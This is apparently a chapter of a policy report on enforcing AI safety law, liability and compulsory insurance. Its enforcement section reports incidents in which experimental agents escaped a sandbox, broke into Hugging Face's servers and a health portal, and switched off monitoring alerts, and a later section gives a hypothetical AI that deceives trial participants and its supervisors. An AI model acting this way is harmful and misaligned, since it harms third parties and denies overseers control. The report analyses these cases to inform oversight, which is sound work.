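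Aviation regulators penalize violations but are lenient with pilots who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to make these reports in confidence to a system run by NASA, which has received more than two million reports. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty, even if it learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. A rule for AI developers could make the same distinction, with leniency for a company that reports an unexpected failure of its safeguards but not for one that chooses to skip its tests and doesn't report it.

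## The first enforcement cases against AI developers

In July 2026 OpenAI reported a failure of its own safeguards, apparently without any law requiring it to. Four months later California sued the company, partly for telling officials too little. Much of the public record consists of accusations, though OpenAI has admitted some of the facts. By early December no court or regulator had announced a ruling on whether the company broke the law.

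### The Hugging Face breach and other incidents

OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own. The agents ran on two experimental models inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers. On 21 July, OpenAI announced the attack as an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

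The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents acting together for about two and a half days. It repeats OpenAI's statement that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. What OpenAI should have known earlier is in dispute. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

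Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. In June an OpenAI agent had got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several campaign groups filed against five developers, adds two cases that news organisations had traced to Anthropic's models. One model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and another got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in the state of Georgia.

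### Why SB 53 reportedly did not apply

California's frontier AI law had been in force for more than six months when the agents escaped. But the attack fell outside its disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The law's list of critical safety incidents helps explain this. Nobody had stolen OpenAI's model weights. No deaths or injuries were reported, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The damage was also far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The closest category is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, but this excludes tests designed to provoke deception and requires the behaviour to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A court could reasonably disagree with Politico's reading, since agents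 that break out of a sandbox and attack a stranger's servers seem to show such a risk. It would first have to decide whether escaping is a form of deception.

Airlines must report many near misses, because a near miss can reveal a fault before it kills someone. SB 53 does not require AI developers to report most near misses.

OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. Constantin lists three changes:

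- The law should cover frontier models while developers are still training or evaluating them.
- Developers should have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past an outsider's security controls and compromise its confidential information.
- Developers should have to protect against models circumventing internal security controls at every stage of development.

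The proposed definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and probably the Medicare breach if the agent could have reached patients' data. It wouldn't cover a false tip to the police. It might not cover the Georgia case either, since data behind a paywall is for sale rather than confidential. The three changes also leave the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to ask, because a legal duty would impose on its rivals the monitoring costs it had already accepted. That is no argument against the duty, but the request came ten days before the legislature's session ended, which left little time to act on it in 2026.

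### Two complaints that OpenAI broke its own framework

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February and again in September of failing to do so.

The February complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman had called it the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked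 that ability. According to Fortune, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI wrote the rule, found it unclear and published its own interpretation along with the product. SB 53 doesn't settle whose interpretation of an ambiguous framework counts. Courts usually interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they also hesitate to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule. If that hesitation prevails, companies will have another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

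The September complaint is simpler. In May, OpenAI published the document it uses to comply with the law. This *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each category, with different safeguards for each tier. It released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the safety documents for these releases contained no tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune, adding that a company then had to follow through.

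OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk. This is a fair answer on cyberattacks, because readers could see that OpenAI considered the model dangerous. It is a weaker answer on loss of control, the risk that had just materialised in July, because the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, according to the Midas Project.

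OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally but not published them. In that case, it might have followed its framework but failed to meet SB 53's separate duty to publish a summary of its risk assessments. Only an official with access to the company's records could check, and only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. Neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty. If the attorney general sued, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, or at most $12 million if each of the twelve missing tiers did.

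### California's lawsuit

Several states began asking questions soon after the breach. Fifteen of them jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama also issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 24 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

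On 16 November Bonta filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI Group, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation. The caption of his complaint cites two older laws. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code that lets public bodies act against a public nuisance, a term that traditionally covered things like foul smoke or a blocked road. Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening paragraphs cite SB 53.

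SB 53 could still matter to the first claim, because California's courts treat a violation of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies are part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, breaking them would violate SB 53 and therefore the Unfair Competition Law. The state could make the same argument about false statements on catastrophic risk. But it can also win without SB 53 by showing that OpenAI's practices were unfair or misleading.

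### What the state has to prove

To show that OpenAI misled people, the state has to prove that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public. Unlike a private plaintiff, it doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. The complaint contrasts OpenAI's assurances with what the state believes happened.

| OpenAI's assurances, as the state describes them | The state's allegation |
|---|---|
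| OpenAI ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards that its released models have. |
| It monitored its models robustly. | It missed or ignored earlier escapes, and heard of the July attack from the victim. |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to keep models from doing damage outside. | The test environment was "flawed and exploitable", and OpenAI knew the models were dangerous. |

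The last row in particular depends on evidence about what OpenAI knew. The July attack shows that the sandbox was too weak, but a company can be wrong about its defences without deceiving anybody. The case would be much stronger if staff had warned of the weakness in internal messages before OpenAI publicly praised its sandboxes. OpenAI could also argue that some of its assurances were about released products, or were too general for anyone to rely on.

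Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Bonta also cited a research report, published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers for an AI company may well conclude that the company should publish less. The state would reply that OpenAI can't advertise its monitoring to customers while treating failures of that monitoring as a research topic.

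For the nuisance claim, the state must show that OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the public, and that its conduct was a substantial cause. The known victims are particular organisations, so the state relies heavily on future danger, arguing that the next escape could put any service connected to the internet at risk. Judges may hesitate to call such a risk a nuisance.

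California has a precedent for using nuisance law against a dangerous product. In 2000 Santa Clara County sued companies that had made lead paint, and other local governments later joined the case. In 2014 a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to deal with lead paint in homes. An appeal court upheld their liability because they had promoted the paint knowing that it was harmful, but it reduced the number of homes covered. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The case took 19 years, which is a very long time in AI. The appeal court's reasoning explains why the state says OpenAI acted "knowingly".

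### The 80 incidents and the dispute over subpoenas

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. This is the state's account, and OpenAI's own statement may have been longer and more qualified. It is unclear how serious each incident was, and a brief escape that harmed nobody might count the same as the attack on Hugging Face. If the state is right, some were plainly serious, because swarms of experimental agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

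OpenAI had publicly described 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, so the difference doesn't prove concealment, but it suggests that the state's questions turned up information it could not have found in public sources.

California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state alleges in its complaint that the company responded to subpoenas with some publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. A company may have legitimate reasons to redact such documents, since a detailed account of an escape could help someone repeat it. A judge could read the originals in private and decide whether the redactions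 are justified. Because of the lawsuit, California can also now question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask the court to punish a refusal to hand over evidence.

OpenAI has argued publicly that the suit singles it out. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

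The complaint that OpenAI is being singled out is partly true. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had breakouts of their own, and that the evaluation non-profit METR has told Congress that many frontier companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test. But a bad practice doesn't become lawful because competitors share it. If every laboratory knew that agents might escape, the state will also find it easier to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. The steps OpenAI took after July may persuade a judge to be lenient about remedies, but they have less bearing on whether its earlier statements were true.

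### What California is asking for

The state wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the return of money people lost, civil penalties and the surrender of profits from practices it calls unlawful. Smalley gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, one defendant would owe only $200,000 in penalties.

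Counting misleading statements would produce a larger sum. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million under this law and a related one on false advertising, for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. He counted about 275,000 deceptive communications at $1,250 each, and an appeal court later cut the total to $302 million. At the maximum of $2,500 per violation, a court would have to find 400,000 violations to reach $1 billion, the penalty that would deter the example developer if it had an even chance of escaping punishment.

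Having to give up profits could cost OpenAI more. In 2003 California's Supreme Court refused to let private plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to make a company give up its profits, except to recover what the company had taken from them. Since 2024 a statute has let the attorney general ask for those profits. But experimental models earn nothing until the company sells them, so the state would have to show that careless testing brought later products to market sooner, and then estimate what OpenAI earned in the time it saved.

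An order about testing might benefit the public more than any of the money. The court could require OpenAI to monitor every experimental agent, strengthen its sandboxes and report each escape within days. This would fill the gap in SB 53 without a new statute, but only for one company, and a judge with no technical staff would be responsible for checking compliance. Much depends on that checking. Facebook is said to have violated the FTC's first order against it within months.

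### Europe and the research exemption

The European Commission's AI law reaches further, but the Commission is less certain that it covers the incidents. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers in August. By mid-October the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, Euronews reported. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Opening an investigation would not itself be a finding against either company.

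Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over this kind of testing. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models at that stage. OpenAI's experimental models were not on sale in July, so the Act's plain wording favours the company.

The opposing case begins with the fact that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents ended up on the internet, attacking a real company. Nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to leave the test environment, so the developers can answer that, under the Act, such testing means a deliberate trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory.

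The Commission may have a better argument based on how developers build models. Its July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and including later versions that the same company develops from it. If OpenAI made the experimental models from one it already sold in Europe, its duty to assess and reduce that model's risks might cover them too. The Commission could request information to find out whether it did. The Code of Practice, which both companies signed, also calls for risk assessment throughout a model's development, but the Commission can impose fines only for breaches of the Act.

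If the exemption covers internal testing, European duties will be weakest when a model is most dangerous, before the developer has added the safeguards that customers get. A developer could also put off those duties by using a powerful model for its own research and delaying its sale. SB 53 is broader in this respect because it requires frameworks to address the risks of internal use, although its reporting rules did not cover the July attack.

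### The suit to halt frontier development

Four days before California sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI companies of Elon Musk's SpaceX in the same court. These campaign groups made a much more drastic demand than California did. They want to stop the five from developing more advanced models, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported. The groups' lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

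The groups rely only on the Unfair Competition Law. They argue that the companies don't understand their own models, can't reliably control them and are already causing harm. As evidence of the danger, they quote the companies' leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. In an investor document filed that week, Anthropic also wrote that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

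These statements show that the companies foresaw the risk, but not that taking it is illegal. Several of the same people also say that AI's benefits justify careful development. A court can act against "unfair" practices that no specific statute forbids, but judges tend to leave decisions this large to legislators, who in California have recently chosen to regulate frontier development instead of banning it. A judge might also hesitate to rely on an executive's guess about the probability of disaster.

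The groups must also show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property through the practice they challenge. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission. That may help a group that already worked on online safety, but not one that spent money only on preparing a lawsuit.

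Despite its difficulties, the suit addresses competition more directly than California's does. An order against all five would hold them back together, so OpenAI's rivals could not move ahead as they could under an order against OpenAI alone. Another non-profit had sued only OpenAI in late September, arguing that the company "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to control agents it knew were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

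### How far enforcement has got

Hugging Face discovered the July attack, which OpenAI's monitoring did not catch in time. No inspector was watching, and SB 53 apparently gave the state no right to be told. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it, perhaps expecting that Hugging Face would otherwise do so. Australia waited about three months to learn of a breach in its government's systems.

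Once officials knew, they moved quickly by the standards of other industries. California opened an investigation within about six weeks and sued within four months. The FTC took sixteen months from opening its Facebook investigation to announcing a settlement, and that was for breaches of an order already in force. Bonta could move this fast because he used older, broadly worded laws and didn't have to wait for legislators to repair SB 53. However, neither OpenAI nor its rivals can tell from the words "unfair" and "nuisance" how strong a sandbox has to be.

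SB 53's publication duties have also proved useful. A small non-profit with no special access could compare OpenAI's framework with its safety reports and notice that the tiers were missing. But nothing in the law requires the attorney general to respond, and he may reasonably prefer suing over a cyberattack to suing over missing paperwork for a few million dollars in penalties.

No developer has yet paid a fine, surrendered profits or changed its testing under a court order in any of these cases. OpenAI did pause training and add monitoring after July. It may have done so out of concern about its models, its customers or possible lawsuits, and outsiders can't separate these motives. So far, other developers, like the paper mills that watched their neighbours being fined, can learn only that the authorities will sue over an attack on another company. The developer in the example has attacked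 nobody, and if it skips its two months of tests and the accident doesn't happen, there will be no victim to call the company or the state.

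## Liability and compulsory insurance: making developers pay for harm

If the accident happens, its many victims can sue, and the developer in the example would owe them $100 billion for the harm, more than a hundred times the largest fine Europe could impose on it. A 1% chance of owing $100 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion, twice what the company gains by skipping its tests, so it finishes them. No official has to decide how long the tests should last or check that they took place. But this works only if the victims can prove their case and the company can pay.

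### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Tort law lets people sue for accidental harm. The economist Steven Shavell distinguishes two basic rules in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts usually apply negligence and keep strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a neighbour's pet tiger and argues that frontier AI deserves similar treatment.

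In theory, strict liability and negligence make companies equally careful. Under strict liability, the developer compares the $500 million it would gain by releasing two months early with $1 billion of expected damages, and waits. Under negligence, the developer is liable if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Two months of tests cost $500 million in lost profit and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so skipping them is negligent, and the developer waits to avoid liability. If the tests prevented only $300 million of expected harm, the developer would release early under either rule.

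In practice, a court can't measure the 1%. Trout notes that judges and juries mostly compare a company with the rest of its industry, so developers could lower this standard together, just as they could lower Europe's "state of the art" standard. Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide whether a developer was careful enough. Strict liability also affects the decision to build a model at all, which negligence law largely ignores. Weil notes in his summary *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that American courts don't count "not building it" as a reasonable precaution.

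Causation is also hard to prove. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident if it is fully tested and a 2% chance if it is not. If the untested model causes an accident, there is only a 50% chance that testing would have prevented it, and a victim normally has to show that the chance is above 50%. Victims could therefore prove that the company skipped its tests and still lose. Under strict liability, they would only have to show that the model caused the accident.

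In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan nevertheless defends negligence as the main rule for AI. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders as well as attackers. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the attacks the model enabled, with no credit for those it helped prevent. Weil would reward such benefits with subsidies instead. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld adds that many injured people already have health insurance, so strict liability could raise the total cost of insurance by more than the added safety is worth. This objection is weaker for catastrophes, because the losses would exceed most people's own cover.

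Ramakrishnan suggests a compromise for obvious malfunctions. If a model does something that would be a crime or a serious wrong if a person did it, the jury could infer without further proof that the developer was negligent. The break-in to Hugging Face's servers by AI agents would be a good candidate for this rule.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, sometimes without proof of carelessness. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring such claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies after her son's death. But this branch of law developed around products that companies sell, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were not on sale. Ramakrishnan finds that product liability fits poorly when a developer uses a model internally or stores its weights badly.

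### When lawsuits work better than regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. For AI, some of them favor liability and others favor regulation.

- **Knowledge of the risk.** Liability has the advantage when companies understand a danger better than officials do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. AI developers generally do.
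- **Ability to pay.** Liability deters too little when the harm could exceed the company's assets, as an AI catastrophe could.
- **The chance of a lawsuit.** Hugging Face could identify its attacker within days. But if a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out.
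- **Administrative cost.** Regulators have to be paid every year, while lawsuits cost nothing until someone suffers harm. Once they begin they are expensive, with legal and other costs of a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

In a companion paper of the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell showed that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack information and companies expect to escape some of the damages they ought to pay.

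Lawsuits can also reveal what happened inside a company. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model a day before Google's. If this is true, OpenAI made much the same choice as the developer in the example.

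Like heavy fines, the prospect of a lawsuit can discourage a company from investigating its own risks. Ramakrishnan considers this especially dangerous in a field where society depends on developers to discover risks, and calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse". He wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate.

### When the developer can't pay

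A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. If the developer in the example could pay only $40 billion, its expected liability would be

0.01 × $40 billion = $400 million

which is less than the $500 million it gains, so it releases the model early. To find how much it must have at stake before early release stops paying, divide the gain by the probability: $500 million / 0.01 = $50 billion.

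| Most the developer can lose | Expected liability | Average profit from early release |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $300 million |
| $40 billion | $400 million | $100 million |
| $50 billion | $500 million | 0 |
| $100 billion or more | $1 billion | −$500 million |

The problem is worse for rarer, larger accidents. A 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion accident has the same expected cost of $1 billion, but the developer would wait only if it had at least $500 billion to lose.

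Trout used figures from mid-2025 to assess which AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta clearly could, but most start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might manage it if investors were willing to put in more money after a disaster. Both have grown a great deal since mid-2025, but much of a young AI company's value lies in its software and in staff who can leave.

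Victims might therefore collect only a fraction of what such a company was worth. That matters less for deterrence, which depends on what the owners lose. If a $300 billion company collapses after an accident, its shareholders lose $300 billion even if the victims receive $40 billion. The largest developers may already have enough to lose that the early release in the example would not be worth the risk. Liability deters least when a company is running out of money or when the possible harm reaches trillions of dollars.

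Negligence can work better than strict liability for a company that can't pay for all the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets below $1 trillion choosing between a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it would lose everything if either disaster happened, so it has no reason to choose the safer option. Under negligence, choosing the safer option may free it from liability.

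The same happens in the example if testing lowers the chance of an accident from 2% to 1% and the developer can pay at most $40 billion. Under strict liability, its expected bill is $800 million without the tests and $400 million with them. Testing saves it only $400 million, so it skips the tests. Under negligence, it owes nothing if it tests, so testing saves it the full $800 million and it delays the release to run the tests. But if victims also have to prove that testing would have prevented the accident, the expected bill for skipping the tests falls to $400 million or less, and the developer releases early again.

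### Weil's proposal for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that when a smaller accident reveals the danger of a catastrophe, courts should use punitive damages to make the company pay for the harm that could have happened but didn't. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss, and sometimes add punitive damages to punish or deter the wrongdoer. Weil was responding to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which gave tort law a smaller role, mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

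Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

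The developer with $40 billion bears only $400 million of the $1 billion in expected harm. Suppose that skipping the tests also adds a 10% chance of a small accident costing $50 million. To charge the developer for the missing $600 million, the court would have to award punitive damages of

$600 million / 0.10 = $6 billion

whenever the small accident happened. The company could pay that, and the prospect would make it wait. If the small accident had only a 1% chance of happening, the award would have to be $60 billion, more than the company has. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly where such warnings are rare.

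American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the actual harm. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the $6 billion award would be 120 times. Weil thinks courts could change some of these doctrines but prefers legislation, because companies would then know the rule in advance. Any constitutional limit would still apply if a statute removed the need to prove recklessness.

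The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. If one expert in the drug case said 0.2% and another 0.02%, the award would be $2 billion or $200 million, depending on which expert the jury believed. Weil replies that every safety policy rests on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen the system fail. This is only partly convincing, because a regulator can require two months of tests without deciding whether they prevent a 1% risk or a 0.5% risk, while a jury that halves its estimate of the probability also halves the award.

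Companies might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The drug trial's developer could stop its system from lying to patients without reducing the system's tendency to deceive supervisors. Weil would allow punitive damages only where the best precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk, so the jury would have to decide another hard technical question.

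A developer can contribute to harm too indirectly to be held liable. Weil gives the example of Meta openly publishing a model that Chinese developers learn from. Their progress puts pressure on OpenAI, which becomes less careful and causes an accident. No court would hold Meta responsible, so Weil accepts that publishing such models may need direct regulation.

### Insurers as private regulators

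Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. An insurer that expects to pay for an accident has reason to charge careless companies more, inspect them, and refuse to cover the worst.

Suppose the law requires the developer with $40 billion to buy another $20 billion of cover. An insurer that knows about the skipped tests adds 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, to the premium. The company also expects to lose $400 million of its own money, so early release now costs it $600 million, and the company waits. If the insurer refuses to cover an untested model, the company can't legally release it.

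But if the insurer charges the same premium either way, early release still costs the developer only $400 million. Insurance would then give the developer less reason to prevent accidents costing less than $20 billion, because the insurer would pay the whole bill. Insurers can limit this problem, which economists call moral hazard, by making the developer pay part of each loss.

In Trout's model, competition, overconfidence and limited assets make companies less careful than they should be. Insurance can reduce care further through moral hazard, so it helps overall only if the insurer's pricing and inspections increase care by more. Trout expects the greatest benefit for catastrophes that harm outsiders, where market discipline is weakest.

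Insurers have sometimes made industries safer. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout credits them with spreading fire precautions in eighteenth-century Philadelphia and financing crash ratings for cars. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices were also improving then, so insurers were not responsible for the whole decline.

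He warns that a badly designed insurance requirement would do little. If the law demanded only $100 million of cover, an insurer could reasonably add at most $1 million to the premium for the skipped tests. Insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. The richest companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent, so the premium would stay within the group.

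Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that the leading developers insure against catastrophes specifically, and captives would not count. Ideally they would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which could inspect them all and pay for shared safety research. If they didn't, the government could make insurers set up a joint pool. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could gain from such a requirement, but he says that he finished the research before joining and that the company didn't fund it.

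Compulsory insurance would achieve little without liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian working group, because an insurer has no reason to prevent harm that its customer will never have to pay for. In negligence cases, courts judge each company against the industry's usual practice, so a single insurer for the whole industry could profit by keeping safety standards low. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability.

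Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI much safer, because in more than two decades they have mostly failed to do the same for cybersecurity. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers had poor data. Most insurers judged a customer's defences by questionnaire, for fear of losing business if they asked for more, and set premiums mainly by revenue or industry. A company that improved its security therefore often paid no less. When ransomware attacks surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. Some of the lawyers that insurers supplied after a breach kept investigators from recording which defences had been in place, in case the victims sued.

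Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on basics such as a second login check. He adds that even a crude premium discourages excessive activity if it rises with a company's volume of business. But such a premium wouldn't stop the developer in the example from skipping its two months of tests, because it would pay the same either way.

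Trout's proposal would probably work better than the record of cyber insurance suggests. Cyber insurers compete for thousands of customers and can't afford to examine each one closely. An insurer with five customers could employ its own engineers and inspect every company regularly, as American Nuclear Insurers does with power plants. It could also estimate a rare risk more accurately than officials do. According to Trout, nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one in 20,000.

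But an insurer with five customers can't spread its risk, and a flaw in one popular model could bring claims from every industry at once. Commercial insurers cover at most about $20 billion for a single company, and Trout thinks they might charge more than 10% of the sum insured each year for AI catastrophes. That would be over $2 billion a year for the developer in the example. The public would probably benefit more from the insurer's inspections than from its payouts.

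### How America insures nuclear accidents

In the 1950s American insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage per nuclear plant, and companies hesitated to build reactors that could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required plant owners to buy private insurance, added up to $500 million of government money and capped the owners' liability at the total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the cap helped encourage private investment. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with a pool that the owners paid for.

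Today's system has two layers of cover:

1. The owner of each large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance, up from $450 million before January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. That comes to about $15 billion, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates. The owners pay only after an accident, in yearly instalments of about $25 million per reactor.

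Slightly more than $16 billion is available for one accident, including a surcharge for legal costs. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the second layer has never been needed.

The pool provides money for victims but does little to punish the company at fault. The owner of the failed reactor pays the same $158 million per reactor as every other owner. Its larger loss is the reactor. But since every owner would pay for the worst operator's mistake, each has a reason to want the others inspected, and the industry later set up a body to inspect them.

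If five AI developers had to contribute $10 billion each after an accident, the pool would hold $50 billion. But if the developer in the example owed only its own $10 billion share, releasing early would cost it only $100 million on average, so it would go ahead. Its four rivals would each face an extra $100 million in expected costs, giving them good reason to check its tests. To deter the developer directly, the law would have to make the company at fault pay at least $50 billion before the others contributed.

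In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout recommends a version of the nuclear model for AI, in which developers would be strictly liable up to a limit and would have to carry insurance. Weil rejects the comparison. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves.

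Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap a subsidy, because owners don't have to insure against damage above it. Estimates of its value vary widely. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. A later reanalysis of their work cut this to about $2 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000. The estimates depend heavily on how likely the worst accidents are assumed to be, and a cap on AI liability would be at least as hard to value.

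Defenders reply that the cap takes little from victims, since a bankrupt owner couldn't pay them anyway. Japan's experience supports them. Japan set no cap, so the power company TEPCO had unlimited liability for the Fukushima disaster of 2011. TEPCO couldn't pay, and the government had to finance the compensation and take control of the company. In 2016 the government put the total cost at about $190 billion, including dismantling the plant. Unlimited liability hadn't made TEPCO careful enough either. Its own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could flood the site, but the company put off building better defences.

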